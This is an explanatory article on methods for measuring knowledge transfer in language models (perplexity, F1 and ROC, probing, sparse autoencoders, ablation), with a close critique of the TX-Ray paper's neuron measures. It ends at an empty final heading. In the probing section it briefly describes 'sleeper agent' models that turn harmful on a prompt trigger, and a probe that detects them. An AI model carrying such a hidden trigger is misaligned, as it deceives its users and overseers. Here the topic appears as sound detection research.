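# Measuring knowledge transfer in language models: perplexity, probing, interpretability measures, and how explanations can be validated

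## What do perplexity, probing accuracy and a neuron-level measure each record?

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not. As a network learns to predict well, it picks up regularities of grammar, topic and fact, some of which stay useful when it is later applied to other text or another task. Knowledge transfer is the reuse or alteration of what a model learned in one training stage or domain when it moves to another. Researchers can measure it from outside by scoring the model's predictions. They can also train a small classifier on the model's internal activity, or compare what single neurons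 respond to before and after a change. These methods record different things, so their results may not match.

Transfer research studies a model at three stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text by predicting tokens, and researchers study what it learns and when. In zero-shot use, researchers apply the pretrained model to new material without further training to see how much of the earlier learning still applies. (With chatbots, "zero-shot" usually means that the prompt contains no worked examples. In both uses the model's weights stay the same.) In fine-tuning, training continues on a smaller and usually labelled dataset, which can overwrite old knowledge as well as add new knowledge. Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019), in *TX-Ray*, pretrained one small network on Wikipedia text, applied it unchanged to IMDB film reviews, and then fine-tuned it to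 classify those reviews as positive or negative.

### Perplexity

Perplexity rests on a quantity called surprise. If the model gave probability q to the token that in fact came next, its surprise at that token is −log₂ q, in bits. A token with probability 1 carries no surprise, a token with probability 1/2 carries one bit, and each further halving of q adds another. The average over a text of N tokens is the model's cross-entropy on that text, and perplexity is 2 raised to that average:

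H = −(1/N) × (log₂ q₁ + log₂ q₂ + … + log₂ q_N)

perplexity = 2^H

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2 bits, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. Natural logarithms, with e in place of 2, give the same perplexity, which is why many papers write it as an exponential. In lecture slides for the University of Edinburgh, Lascarides describes perplexity as an average branching factor. A perplexity of 4 is the uncertainty of a fair choice among four tokens, and a cross-entropy of 6 bits is that of a fair choice among 64.

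Perplexity depends on both the model and the text. Lascarides tells students that there is no way to tell whether a cross-entropy of 5.2 bits is good, because some language is more predictable than other language, and that models can be compared only on the same corpus. If perplexity rises when a model moves from encyclopedia articles to film reviews, the model may have transferred poorly, or film reviews may just be harder to predict. Comparing models that split text into different tokens is also difficult, because the average is then taken over different units.

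Perplexity also mixes how often the model is right with how confident it is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect in a simplified two-way choice, where a model is right a fraction a of the time and always puts the same probability c on its answer. The natural logarithm of its perplexity is then −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c). A model that is right 85% of the time at 99% confidence gets a perplexity of about 2.01, slightly worse than tossing a coin, which gets exactly 2. A model that is right 80% of the time at 80% confidence gets about 1.65. Selection by perplexity would pick the less accurate model, because perplexity penalises the other model's few confident errors so heavily.

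Perplexity can also hide a rare error because it is based on an average, in which a single wrong bit out of N has only a 1/N share. Veličković and colleagues prove, for a wide class of transformers (the architecture behind most current language models), that if a model copies an ever longer string of bits correctly and with certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while the logarithm of its perplexity on them goes to zero. They tested a small transformer of their own and Google's Gemma 3 4B on a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the two perplexities converged, although the probability of copying the second string correctly fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisier but followed the same trend.

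### Scores for classifiers

Fine-tuned models and probes usually produce a label, such as "positive review", so researchers evaluate them with other summary statistics, all calculated from counts. Suppose that 40 of 100 reviews are positive, and a classifier marks 50 as positive, 30 of them correctly. It has 30 true positives (TP), 20 false positives (FP) and 10 false negatives (FN), the positive reviews it missed.

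Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 30/50 = 0.60

Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 30/40 = 0.75

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.67

Precision is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. F1 doesn't count the negative reviews that the classifier correctly labels negative. It also depends on the cut-off, because most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as "positive".

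The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, a term from radar work, removes the dependence on a single cut-off. It plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), where TN is the number of true negatives, as the cut-off moves from strictest to loosest. In the example above, the false positive rate is 20/60, or 0.33, so that classifier is the point (0.33, 0.75) on the curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If three positive reviews score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negative ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive review scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives an area of 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1.

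F1 and area under the ROC curve measure how well a model performs one task with one set of labels. A model can lose half of what it learned in pretraining and keep its F1 score on film reviews, as long as what it lost was irrelevant to distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones.

### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. To build one, the researcher stops all training of the model, runs labelled text through it, and saves the list of numbers that some layer produces for each token. The labels might be parts of speech: noun, verb, preposition. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the label from the saved numbers alone and scores it on text held back from its training. That score is the probing accuracy. In the simplest case, which Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, write out, the probe is linear:

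p(t | h) = softmax(W h)

Here h is the list of numbers for one token, t is a tag, and W is a table of weights the probe learns. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With 1,500 numbers per token and 12 tags, W has 18,000 entries.

A high score shows that a classifier of this kind can recover the property from the model's activity. It is harder to tell how much of the score is due to the model, as Pimentel and colleagues show by considering probes at both extremes of complexity. With very simple probes, random vectors and bare word codes (which record only which word is present) almost always seemed to encode more grammar than BERT, a large pretrained text encoder. They call this result nonsensical. It arises because easy tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, depend mostly on the identity of the word, which a word code supplies in the form easiest for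 a probe to use. At the other extreme, a probe of unlimited power can recover from BERT's activity whatever it could have worked out from the sentence, so its accuracy depends on the sentence and hardly at all on the model. They therefore recommend reporting accuracy and probe complexity together, as a curve.

A probe can also recover a property that the model does not use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, point out that activity can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. This does not matter when the probe serves only as an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches on harmful behaviour. The probe separated triggered from untriggered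 prompts with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A claim about what fine-tuning did to a model's knowledge needs further evidence that the model uses the property the probe recovers.

### Neurons, features and ablation

A neuron is one unit of the network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Neuron-level measures of transfer compare activations between two stages of training or two kinds of text. TX-Ray, for instance, collects the tokens on which each neuron was the most active in its layer, and measures change as the distance between two such collections. This kind of measure needs no labels and gives a value for every neuron, whereas perplexity gives one for the whole model. But it relies on the assumption that a neuron's collection of tokens can be called its knowledge.

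That assumption is often unreliable because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. One explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many neurons. Much recent work therefore looks for features, usually defined as directions in activation space, which are fixed patterns across many neurons.

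The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for finding them. It is a second, smaller network with two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the decoder. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, and the constant λ sets how hard it pushes them towards zero. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and a person or another language model names it by reading the texts on which it is most active. A crosscoder extends the method to several models or checkpoints at once, so that a researcher can follow the same feature from one to the next. Neither tool comes with a guarantee that the original network computes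 with these features. Training includes no test of that, and Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may play no causal role.

To find out whether a part matters, researchers remove it. Ablation replaces the activation of a neuron, feature or direction with something uninformative (zero, its average value, or its value on an unrelated input) while the rest of the computation runs as normal. The effect is the drop in some score M:

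effect of S on input x = M(model on x) − M(model on x with S replaced)

Pruning is permanent ablation. Ablation provides causal evidence, which perplexity and probing scores do not, but its results can be ambiguous. The size of the effect depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Removing a component the model was using may have no effect, because another component may hold the same information and compensate. Removing almost any component also does some damage, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the effect of removing random sets of components of the same size.

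### Two kinds of ground truth

People who work on explanations often complain that they lack ground truth, a correct explanation to check against. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth. The first is the set of features that determine an example's class in the process that generated the data. The second is the set of features that influence the model's output, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship.

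Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. It is separate from plausibility, which is how believable the explanation seems to a human reader. Suppose every review in a collection of film reviews that mentions a certain actor is favourable. Words of praise make those reviews favourable, but a classifier trained on the collection may rely on the actor's name instead. An explanation that highlights the praise then matches the ground truth about the data but is wrong about the model. The faithful explanation highlights the name, which most readers will think is a mistake. Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse because a person inspecting an explanation usually knows what makes a review favourable but not what the network does.

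In principle, researchers can determine what a model relies on by removing a component of the input, running the model again, and recording how much the output changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a component's true importance by this kind of intervention. But components can rarely be removed cleanly from natural data. A sentence with a gap or a stand-in word may be unlike anything the model saw in training, in which case the output changes partly because the input is odd. Synthetic datasets avoid this problem because researchers construct them so that each component can be removed cleanly, but the data are artificial.

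There is no ground truth for how much a given neuron's knowledge changed during fine-tuning, so the natural way to check a new measure of transfer is to compare it with established ones. Rethmeier and colleagues do this when they ask whether theirs "coincide with conventional metrics like perplexity". But perplexity became the reference because it is familiar and takes little compute, and it doesn't describe what happens inside the network. A new measure that matches perplexity perfectly adds no numerical information, and if the two diverge, either may be at fault and the comparison alone can't show which. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compare this to judging a clustering algorithm on unlabeled data, where only internal criteria are available.

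### What "agreement" can mean

Whether such a comparison is worth much depends on what one counts as agreement. Four different findings go by that word.

- Two measures can level off together during training. Rethmeier and colleagues use this sense when they check that changes in their neurons settle down as the training loss does. It is easy to satisfy. Learning slows as training goes on, so almost any quantity computed from the network settles too, including the distance that the weights move in each pass through the data, which has no particular connection to grammar or film reviews.

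- Two measures can rank models alike. Here a researcher takes, say, ten models, orders them by perplexity and again by probing accuracy, and computes a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The common clock of a training run no longer helps, though a common cause such as model size still can. Established measures do not always pass this test among themselves: in the two-way choice above, perplexity and accuracy put the same two models in opposite orders, and a new measure could match only one of them.

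- Two measures can predict the same later outcome. A researcher records both before fine-tuning and checks how well each forecasts the F1 score afterwards. This brings in a fact that neither measure contains, which makes the test considerably more informative. Two measures may still succeed by different routes, and if a forecast from both together beats a forecast from either alone, they are picking up different information.

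- Two measures can single out the same parts under intervention. Barez and colleagues give one version as a formula, the correlation between the importance that a method assigns to a component and the measured effect of replacing it. Perplexity by itself names no parts, so it has to enter as the score M: remove each neuron in turn, recompute perplexity, and see whether the neurons whose loss does most damage are the ones that the new measure picked out.

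Only agreement under intervention bears directly on what the model relies on, and even there, both results can be correct when they don't match. For example, a neuron might respond to prepositions before fine-tuning and to names of actors afterwards. A measure of change will give it a high value, but if several other neurons respond to the same names, removing this one may leave perplexity and F1 unchanged. The measure of change records how much the neuron changed, while the removal test records how much the model depends on it.

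## Do TX-Ray's neuron distances agree with perplexity and parts of speech?

Rethmeier and colleagues at first claimed that TX-Ray's measures of neuron change coincide with perplexity. They also claimed that the method can show a network learning parts of speech early in training, and they kept that claim in the published paper. Neither claim is well supported, mostly because of how the method turns activations into a distance.

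### From activations to a distance

TX-Ray adapts activation maximisation, a computer vision practice in which researchers describe a neuron by the images that activate it most. For each token in a text, TX-Ray instead finds the neuron that responds most strongly. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run a text through the network. At every token, note which neuron in the layer has the highest activation, how high that activation is, and which token produced it. Ignore all the other neurons.
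2. For each neuron, collect the tokens it "won" in this way. If it won the same word several times, average the activations.
3. Divide each average by the sum of that neuron's averages, so that the values add up to 1. The result is the neuron's preference distribution.
4. Repeat this at another stage of training, or on another text, and compute the distance between the neuron's two distributions.

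Suppose a neuron was the most active one on "good" twice, at 0.8 and 0.6, and on "great" once, at 0.7. Both words average 0.7, so the preference distribution is (0.5, 0.5). After further training the averages are 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "great", which gives (0.9, 0.1). TX-Ray compares the two with the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The sum runs over every word that occurs in either distribution, and a word missing from one of them has probability zero there. In the example, the square roots of the probabilities are 0.707 and 0.707 before, and 0.949 and 0.316 after. The squared differences are 0.058 and 0.153, which add up to 0.211. The square root of that is 0.459, and dividing by √2 gives a distance of 0.32. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no words in common.

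TX-Ray also counts the distinct words on a neuron's list, which Rethmeier and colleagues call its length. In the notes to their code, they read a shrinking list as a sign that the neuron has specialised and a growing one as a sign that it responds more generally. They also sort neurons by whether they won any tokens before and after the change. A "shared" neuron won tokens both before and after, so it has two distributions to compare. An "avoided" neuron won tokens only before and a "gained" neuron only after, so each has just one distribution.

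The distances depend heavily on two design choices. First, TX-Ray keeps only the highest activation for each token. In a layer of 1,500 neurons it uses one activation in 1,500, so a neuron that came a close second on every preposition in the corpus, but never first on any token, would have an empty list. (The code can work with all activations, but the paper relies on the maxima.) Second, TX-Ray averages activations by word, which removes word frequency from the distribution. Suppose a neuron has the highest activation for "the" 900 times and for "Walden" once, with the same average activation for both words. Each word gets 0.5. If another neuron has the highest activation for "Walden" at the next snapshot, the distribution becomes (1, 0) and the distance is 0.54, although the first neuron responds to the other 900 tokens as before. Lists with hundreds of words are less sensitive to a single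 change, but a rare word still counts as much as a common one.

### What changed during pretraining

Rethmeier and colleagues studied an LSTM (long short-term memory network) with one layer of 1,500 units. An LSTM, an older design than the transformer, reads text one token at a time and carries a running state forward. They trained the network to predict the next word on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, for 50 epochs (passes through the training text). They then applied TX-Ray to snapshots from epochs 1, 48 and 49.

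The network had 544 shared neurons between epochs 1 and 48, and 1,335 between epochs 48 and 49, so at least 791 neurons won tokens at epoch 48 after winning none at epoch 1. A large part of the layer therefore became active during training. The neurons also stabilized. The average neuron distance was 99.92% smaller between epochs 48 and 49 than between epochs 1 and 48. The mean length of a neuron's list fell from 944.76 words at epoch 1 to 524.55 at epoch 48 and 519.34 at epoch 49.

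The shorter lists may reflect specialisation, but they could also arise because more neurons are sharing a fixed total of 400,000 tokens. The average is about 735 wins per neuron with 544 neurons, and about 300 with 1,335. That drop alone would shorten the lists, even if no neuron became more selective. The true effect is probably smaller, because 544 is a minimum for epoch 1: some neurons may have won tokens then and lost them all later. Separating the two explanations would require comparing neurons at equal numbers of wins, for instance by drawing 200 winning tokens at random from each neuron at each epoch and counting the distinct words.

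The published figures also appear inconsistent. Each token has one winning neuron, so the neurons' lists can't have more entries in total than the text has tokens. But 544 neurons with an average of 944.76 words make about 514,000 entries, and 1,335 neurons with an average of 524.55 make about 700,000, both well above the limit of 400,000. The notes to the code also define "Hellinger length", the number of words that occur in either of two distributions. These lengths could total up to 800,000, so the averages may describe pairs of snapshots rather than single ones.

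The 99.92% drop is also odd. No Hellinger distance exceeds 1, so the average distance between epochs 48 and 49 would have to be 0.0008 or less. Yet a neuron with 520 equally weighted words moves by about 0.03 if it loses one of them, and the mean length fell by five words over the same epoch. Both figures could be right if the changes were concentrated in a few neurons or in words with almost no weight, or if the average was of some other kind. Even without these numbers, it is believable that changes were large early and small late, but the numbers are too unreliable to support a finer comparison with anything else.

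### The same network on film reviews

For the zero-shot stage, Rethmeier and colleagues ran IMDB film reviews through the unchanged pretrained network. They found 1,323 neurons, 88% of the layer, that had the highest activation on some tokens in the Wikipedia text and some in the reviews. They found almost the same number when they compared two consecutive epochs on Wikipedia text alone.

The count is weak evidence that nearly all the pretrained knowledge carried over to film reviews, because a neuron is shared if it wins just one token in each text. With 400,000 tokens and 1,500 neurons, each neuron wins 267 tokens on average, so a neuron has to be quite unusual to win none. The count could stay near its maximum even if the network had become useless at predicting the next word of a review.

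The distances have the opposite weakness, because they can be large when nothing in the network has changed. In zero-shot use the weights are fixed, so every difference between a neuron's two distributions comes from the text. Suppose a neuron responds equally to "valley", "scene" and "plot", but the Wikipedia sample contains only "valley" and "scene", and the reviews contain only "scene" and "plot". The two distributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and their distance is 0.71, although the neuron responds to each word identically in both runs. Splitting the Wikipedia text in half and running both halves through the same network would give a baseline for the distances when neither the model nor the domain has changed. Only the excess over that baseline could be due to the move to film reviews, and part of the excess would still come from vocabulary.

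Like neuron distance, perplexity depends on the text as well as the model, but this shared weakness doesn't make the two measures agree. The distance of 0.71 in the example comes from which words occur, while perplexity depends on how well the model predicts them.

### Whether the distances coincide with perplexity

In the abstract of December 2019, Rethmeier and colleagues wrote that their measures of neuron change coincide with perplexity, and also that the measures complement perplexity, ROC and F scores. Both statements can be true, but they are in tension. If the measures complement perplexity, they must disagree with it in some cases, and a reader would want to know which ones.

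The TX-Ray paper gives no perplexity values alongside the neuron distances and no correlation between them, so we can't tell whether the two agree. The only related evidence is that, across the three snapshots, the neurons changed a lot before epoch 48 and hardly at all after it, and the training loss had also levelled off by epoch 48.

This observation compares intervals of very different lengths, since epochs 1 to 48 span 47 epochs and epochs 48 to 49 span only one. If a network kept drifting at the same speed in the same direction, its distance over one epoch would be 1/47 of its distance over 47 epochs, a drop of 98%. If it wandered at random instead, its distance would grow roughly with the square root of time, and the drop would be 85%. So most of a 99.92% drop could appear in a network whose learning had not slowed at all. The reported drop is still larger than in either case. It corresponds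 to a factor of 1,250, and dividing by 47 leaves a factor of about 27 for real slowing, assuming a steady drift. Because the distance can't exceed 1, it may also understate how far the neurons moved over the long interval. The slowing is probably real, but much less dramatic than the reported figure.

Real slowing also wouldn't be unique to TX-Ray, since almost any quantity computed from a network changes less as its training converges. To show that preference distributions track perplexity in particular, one would have to show that they track it better than the distance between the weights of two snapshots, which takes very little computation.

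Neuron distances and perplexity might move differently at some points in an ordinary training run. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a two-layer LSTM on Wikipedia, also for 50 epochs, and cut the optimiser's step size to a quarter whenever the loss on held-out text went up. At those points the test loss dipped. Smaller steps usually change the weights less, so one would expect neuron distances to shrink just as prediction suddenly improved. Whether TX-Ray's distances would do so is an open question that could be answered with snapshots from before and after such a cut, but not with those from epochs 1, 48 and 49.

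The film reviews could have provided another test, because the weights are fixed in that experiment and elapsed training time therefore can't create agreement. One could compute each review's perplexity and how far its winning neurons depart from their Wikipedia preferences, then check whether the reviews that the model predicts worst also show the largest departures. The analysis would have to control for review length and rare words, which tend to raise both numbers. A correlation over thousands of reviews that remained after those adjustments would be much better evidence than two curves that both flatten.

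Rethmeier and colleagues dropped both statements from the abstract in their 2020 revision, and neither appears in the version published that August in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In the published abstract, they instead claim that removing neurons on the basis of TX-Ray can improve results on test data, and they include the claim about parts of speech. Abstracts change for many reasons, including space, and the change is not a retraction. But anyone who cites TX-Ray to show that neuron measures agree with perplexity is citing a sentence that is not in the published abstract.

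### Whether the activations show parts of speech

The evidence on parts of speech comes from activation mass, which Rethmeier and colleagues define as the sum of a neuron's maximal activations. They tag every token with its part of speech and calculate the percentage of activation mass that falls on each tag. They compare these percentages with how often each tag occurs in the corpus, both early and late in pretraining. The corpus is WikiText-2 in the paper, but the notes to the code refer to tag frequencies in IMDB. The percentages resemble the frequencies early in pretraining, which Rethmeier and colleagues take as a sign that the network has begun to learn parts of speech.

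The resemblance may be a product of the counting. Each token contributes exactly one maximum to the total, whichever neuron it comes from. If a tag t occurs n_t times and its maxima average m_t, then

share of t = (n_t × m_t) / Σ (n_s × m_s)

where the sum runs over all tags s. If the averages are the same for every tag, they cancel, and the share is just the tag's frequency in the corpus. If the averages are merely similar, the share is close to that frequency. Here is an invented text of 100 tokens in which the averages differ by as much as an eighth:

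| Part of speech | Tokens | Average maximum | Activation mass | Share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50 | 0.80 | 40.0 | 47.9% |
| Verbs | 30 | 0.85 | 25.5 | 30.5% |
| Determiners | 20 | 0.90 | 18.0 | 21.6% |

The shares are quite close to the frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the calculation did not require the network to represent nouns as a category. There is some reason to expect similar averages in practice, because the output of an LSTM unit always lies between −1 and 1, which leaves little room for the highest of 1,500 such values to vary. All the activations would be smaller in an untrained network, but the shares depend only on the ratios between tags, and there is no reason to expect random weights to produce much higher activations for verbs as a class than for nouns.

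This is an inference from the definition of activation mass, not an experimental result, and it depends on how the mass is calculated. If the mass is the sum of the maximum activations over all tokens, the argument holds. If it is the sum of the per-word averages used in the preference distributions, then "the" counts once for each neuron that was ever most active on it, however often the word occurs. Because there are many different nouns and few determiners, nouns would then have a much larger share of the mass than of the corpus, and determiners a much smaller one. In that case, a match with the corpus frequencies would need another explanation. The definition as a sum of maximal activations fits the token-by-token reading better. Running the same text through an untrained copy of the network and making the same plot would settle the question in minutes.

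Single neurons would give better evidence than the totals. If prepositions are 12% of the corpus but 90% of one neuron's mass falls on them, corpus frequencies don't explain the difference. The result would still need to be checked against an untrained network. There, the vector for "of" may happen to activate one unit more than any other, and "of" is so common that this unit would look like a preposition detector. A convincing detector would have to be the most active unit for many different prepositions, including rare ones, but not for similarly common words of other classes.

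### What Saphra and Lopez measured

Rethmeier and colleagues did not train a probe for parts of speech (POS). To support their reading, they cite *Language Models Learn POS First* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), a three-page paper which reports that a language model learns parts of speech early in training and continues to learn about topic throughout. Any agreement between TX-Ray and probing would have to depend on this finding, but Saphra and Lopez obtained it with a method other than probing, which they describe in a longer paper.

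They trained their language model on more than 227 million tokens of Wikipedia, and separately trained small LSTMs as taggers. They reasoned that if a language model represents parts of speech, its internal activity should resemble that of a network trained only to predict them. The taggers take the same kind of text as input but predict the next word's tag instead of the word itself. One tagger learned 17 broad parts of speech, and another learned 36 finer ones. Two learned semantic tags, which distinguish meanings that parts of speech don't. For example, a comma gets a different semantic tag depending on whether it stands for "and" or "or". The last tagger predicted which of 100 Wikipedia articles a word came from, as a stand-in for topic.

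To compare two networks whose units don't correspond, they used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). Both networks read the same test text, which gives a table of activations for each network, with one row per token. SVCCA first reduces each table to the directions that account for 99% of its variance, since the rest is mostly noise. It then finds a weighted combination of columns from each table such that the two correlate as strongly as possible across all the tokens, and repeats this to find further pairs. A score near 1 means the two networks carry much the same information in different arrangements, and a score of 0 means they have nothing in common.

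Saphra and Lopez established what high and low scores look like in practice, which the TX-Ray comparison does not do. For the upper limit, they trained a second language model of the same design on the same data from different starting weights. The similarity between the two models rose during training to about 0.64, so no tagger could be expected to score higher. For the lower limit, they trained the taggers again on randomly shuffled tags. Those scores were above zero because even a network that memorises nonsense labels is shaped by its input sentences. Only the gap between the scores of the real and shuffled taggers therefore reflects grammar or topic.

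In the recurrent layers, which carry information from word to word, the language model most resembled the tagger for broad parts of speech. It was less similar to the semantic tagger and least similar to the topic tagger. The topic score took longest to stabilise and was even lower than the score for the tagger with shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez infer that, early in training, the model discarded the context needed to identify a topic, then regained some as it learned to retain words over longer distances. The word-embedding layer, which processes one word at a time, by contrast began similar to its counterparts in all the taggers and grew less similar as it specialised in predicting words.

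The ordering may partly reflect differences in the data. The text for broad parts of speech and for topic came from the language model's own training data, which Saphra and Lopez point out may have raised those scores, while the semantic tags came from a different corpus. The comparison between broad parts of speech and topic is cleaner because both taggers used the same articles, but their accuracy differed. On test text, the tagger for broad parts of speech predicted 50% of next tags correctly and the one for topic 36%, although topic had 100 classes and parts of speech only 17.

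Saphra and Lopez, whose paper Rethmeier and colleagues rely on for parts of speech, also ran probes. At each epoch they trained a classifier to read the tags off the model's activations. Its performance stayed roughly constant through training, while the model's predictions improved and its internal activity changed a great deal. They concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns, and used only SVCCA from then on. They suspected that a probe can simply memorise which tag goes with which word, about as well early in training as late. It is also possible that the probe was right and the information it looked for was there from the first epoch. Either way, probing accuracy and perplexity did not move together in this experiment.

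"Early" also means different things in the two experiments. One epoch for Saphra and Lopez was 227 million tokens. WikiText-2 has about two million, so the TX-Ray network had seen less than a hundredth as much text by the end of its first epoch. It may well have learned something about parts of speech by then, since they are among the easier patterns in language to learn, but the finding from the larger run doesn't show that it had.

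### Whether a list of words describes a neuron

All of TX-Ray's numbers depend on the assumption that the words a neuron responds to most strongly fairly describe what it does. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this assumption on BERT in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. They call their work a cautionary tale and the first large-scale attempt to apply activation maximisation to a large pretrained language model.

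They sampled 924 neurons from all 12 layers. For each neuron, they searched for the input that activated it most, starting from random numbers and adjusting them over 5,000 steps to raise the activation. The input could be any weighted blend of the roughly 30,000 items in BERT's vocabulary. They then tried each item on its own and noted which one activated the neuron most. The blends reached an average activation of 42.5, and the best single items averaged 1.28, about 3% of that.

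The free inputs didn't resemble words either. Baeumel and colleagues measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The word nearest to a neuron's ideal input had an average similarity of 0.12 to it. By comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". In 99.7% of cases, the nearest word wasn't the one that activated the neuron most. They conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words, and that a description in words is not faithful to them.

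The 3% is less serious than it looks, because no text could ever produce the ideal inputs. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs may be adversarial, meaning that they exploit quirks in how the network responds to inputs unlike any real text. How strongly an impossible input could activate a neuron may not matter if the question is how the neuron responds to English. They also fed BERT single words without context, whereas TX-Ray records responses to running text. BERT is also a 12-layer transformer, so it may divide processing among its neurons differently from a one-layer LSTM.

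Baeumel and colleagues' experiment with groups of neurons is a bigger problem for TX-Ray. For each of 100 words, they selected the neurons that responded most and searched for an input that would activate the whole group. With groups of 10, the resulting input was almost never closest to the original word. When they chose larger groups by how near each neuron came to its own maximum, the input was closest to the original word in 48% of cases with 100 neurons, 67% with 250 and 65% with 450. They suggest that BERT encodes a word in a cluster of 250 to 450 neurons. They concede that choosing neurons by their response to a word and then recovering that word may seem circular, but the method was just as circular for groups of 10, which almost never recovered the word.

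If something similar holds in an LSTM, recording only the most active neuron for each token can be misleading. Suppose 300 neurons respond to "river", and the two strongest have activations of 0.81 and 0.80. After another epoch, they have 0.80 and 0.81. The pattern over the 300 neurons is practically unchanged, but "river" has moved from one neuron's list to the other's, and TX-Ray registers a change in both. Conversely, the strongest neuron may remain the strongest while the activations of the other 299 change considerably, and TX-Ray would indicate that the knowledge of rivers had not moved.

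A list of the words that activate a neuron can mislead even when it looks coherent. Baeumel and colleagues cite *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021), which found that the sentences that activated a BERT neuron most strongly often shared a clear theme, but that the same neuron had an unrelated theme in a different dataset. TX-Ray's zero-shot comparison uses the same weights to compare a neuron's words on Wikipedia with its words on film reviews. A neuron that seems to have switched from the names of battles to the names of actors may have been responding in both cases to the same thing, which neither list reveals.

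## Does pruning neurons and watching the F1 score validate the measure?

If a measure marks some neurons as relevant to a task, removing them should lower the task score, and removing the ones it marks as irrelevant should barely change it. This check doesn't rely on perplexity or any other established measure being right. Rethmeier and colleagues ran it on their fine-tuned network by pruning four groups of neurons and recording the F1 score each time. This is the best evidence they offer for TX-Ray, but the experiment lacks the controls needed to make it convincing, and removal tests are hard to interpret even with those controls.

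### What fine-tuning changed

Rethmeier and colleagues attached a one-layer classifier to the LSTM they had pretrained on Wikipedia. The classifier takes the network's state after the last token of a review and outputs a probability that the review is positive. During fine-tuning they kept the word vectors fixed and dropped next-word prediction, so any change in the 1,500 units had to come from the review labels. They stopped training at an F1 score of about 80% on the test reviews, aiming to avoid overfitting, in which the network learns peculiarities of the training reviews that don't hold for others.

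They then ran the same IMDB text through the network before and after fine-tuning and listed the tokens that each neuron won. They found 85 gained neurons and 675 shared neurons, about half of the 1,323 shared neurons they had found when comparing Wikipedia text with reviews in the unchanged network. The other 740 won nothing after fine-tuning. At least 648 of these were avoided neurons, because at least 1,323 neurons had won tokens on the reviews before fine-tuning and only 675 of them still did. That leaves at most 92 that won no tokens either time. Rethmeier and colleagues treat the 740 as one group of "dead" neurons and conclude that supervision erased about half of the encoder.

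Activity also became very concentrated after fine-tuning, with 20 neurons holding 83% of the activation mass. One of the gained neurons has a list of 141 words, including "great", "superb" and "disappointing", while another's list contains only "walter". Rethmeier and colleagues suggest that the second may detect reviews of the television series *Breaking Bad*, but one word is weak evidence for that. A third gained neuron, whose only word is "archer", has a total activation of 0.48, which could come from a single token.

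### The four prunings

| Neurons removed | Share of activation mass | Change in training F1 | Change in test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 that won no tokens | none | +3.65% | +2.80% |
| 20 least active | 0.004% | −3.79% | 0.00% |
| 20 most active | 83.12% | −4.99% | −1.43% |
| 85 gained | 3.006% | −3.71% | −3.87% |

The changes are relative to the unpruned score, so a fall from 80 to 77 counts as −3.75%. On the test reviews, pruning the 85 gained neurons lowered F1 by about 3.1 points, and pruning the 20 most active lowered it by about 1.1.

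Rethmeier and colleagues think the first result occurred because pruning removed noise, which made the network more general. They think the 20 least active neurons had overfitted, because removing them hurt only the training score and each had a list of exactly one word. They consider the 20 most active neurons important but also overfitted, since removing them lowered the training score much more than the test score. Removing the gained neurons lowered both scores about equally. They think this is because the knowledge in neurons with a history in pretraining is partly duplicated elsewhere in the network, while the knowledge in the gained neurons is not.

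### What the prunings leave open

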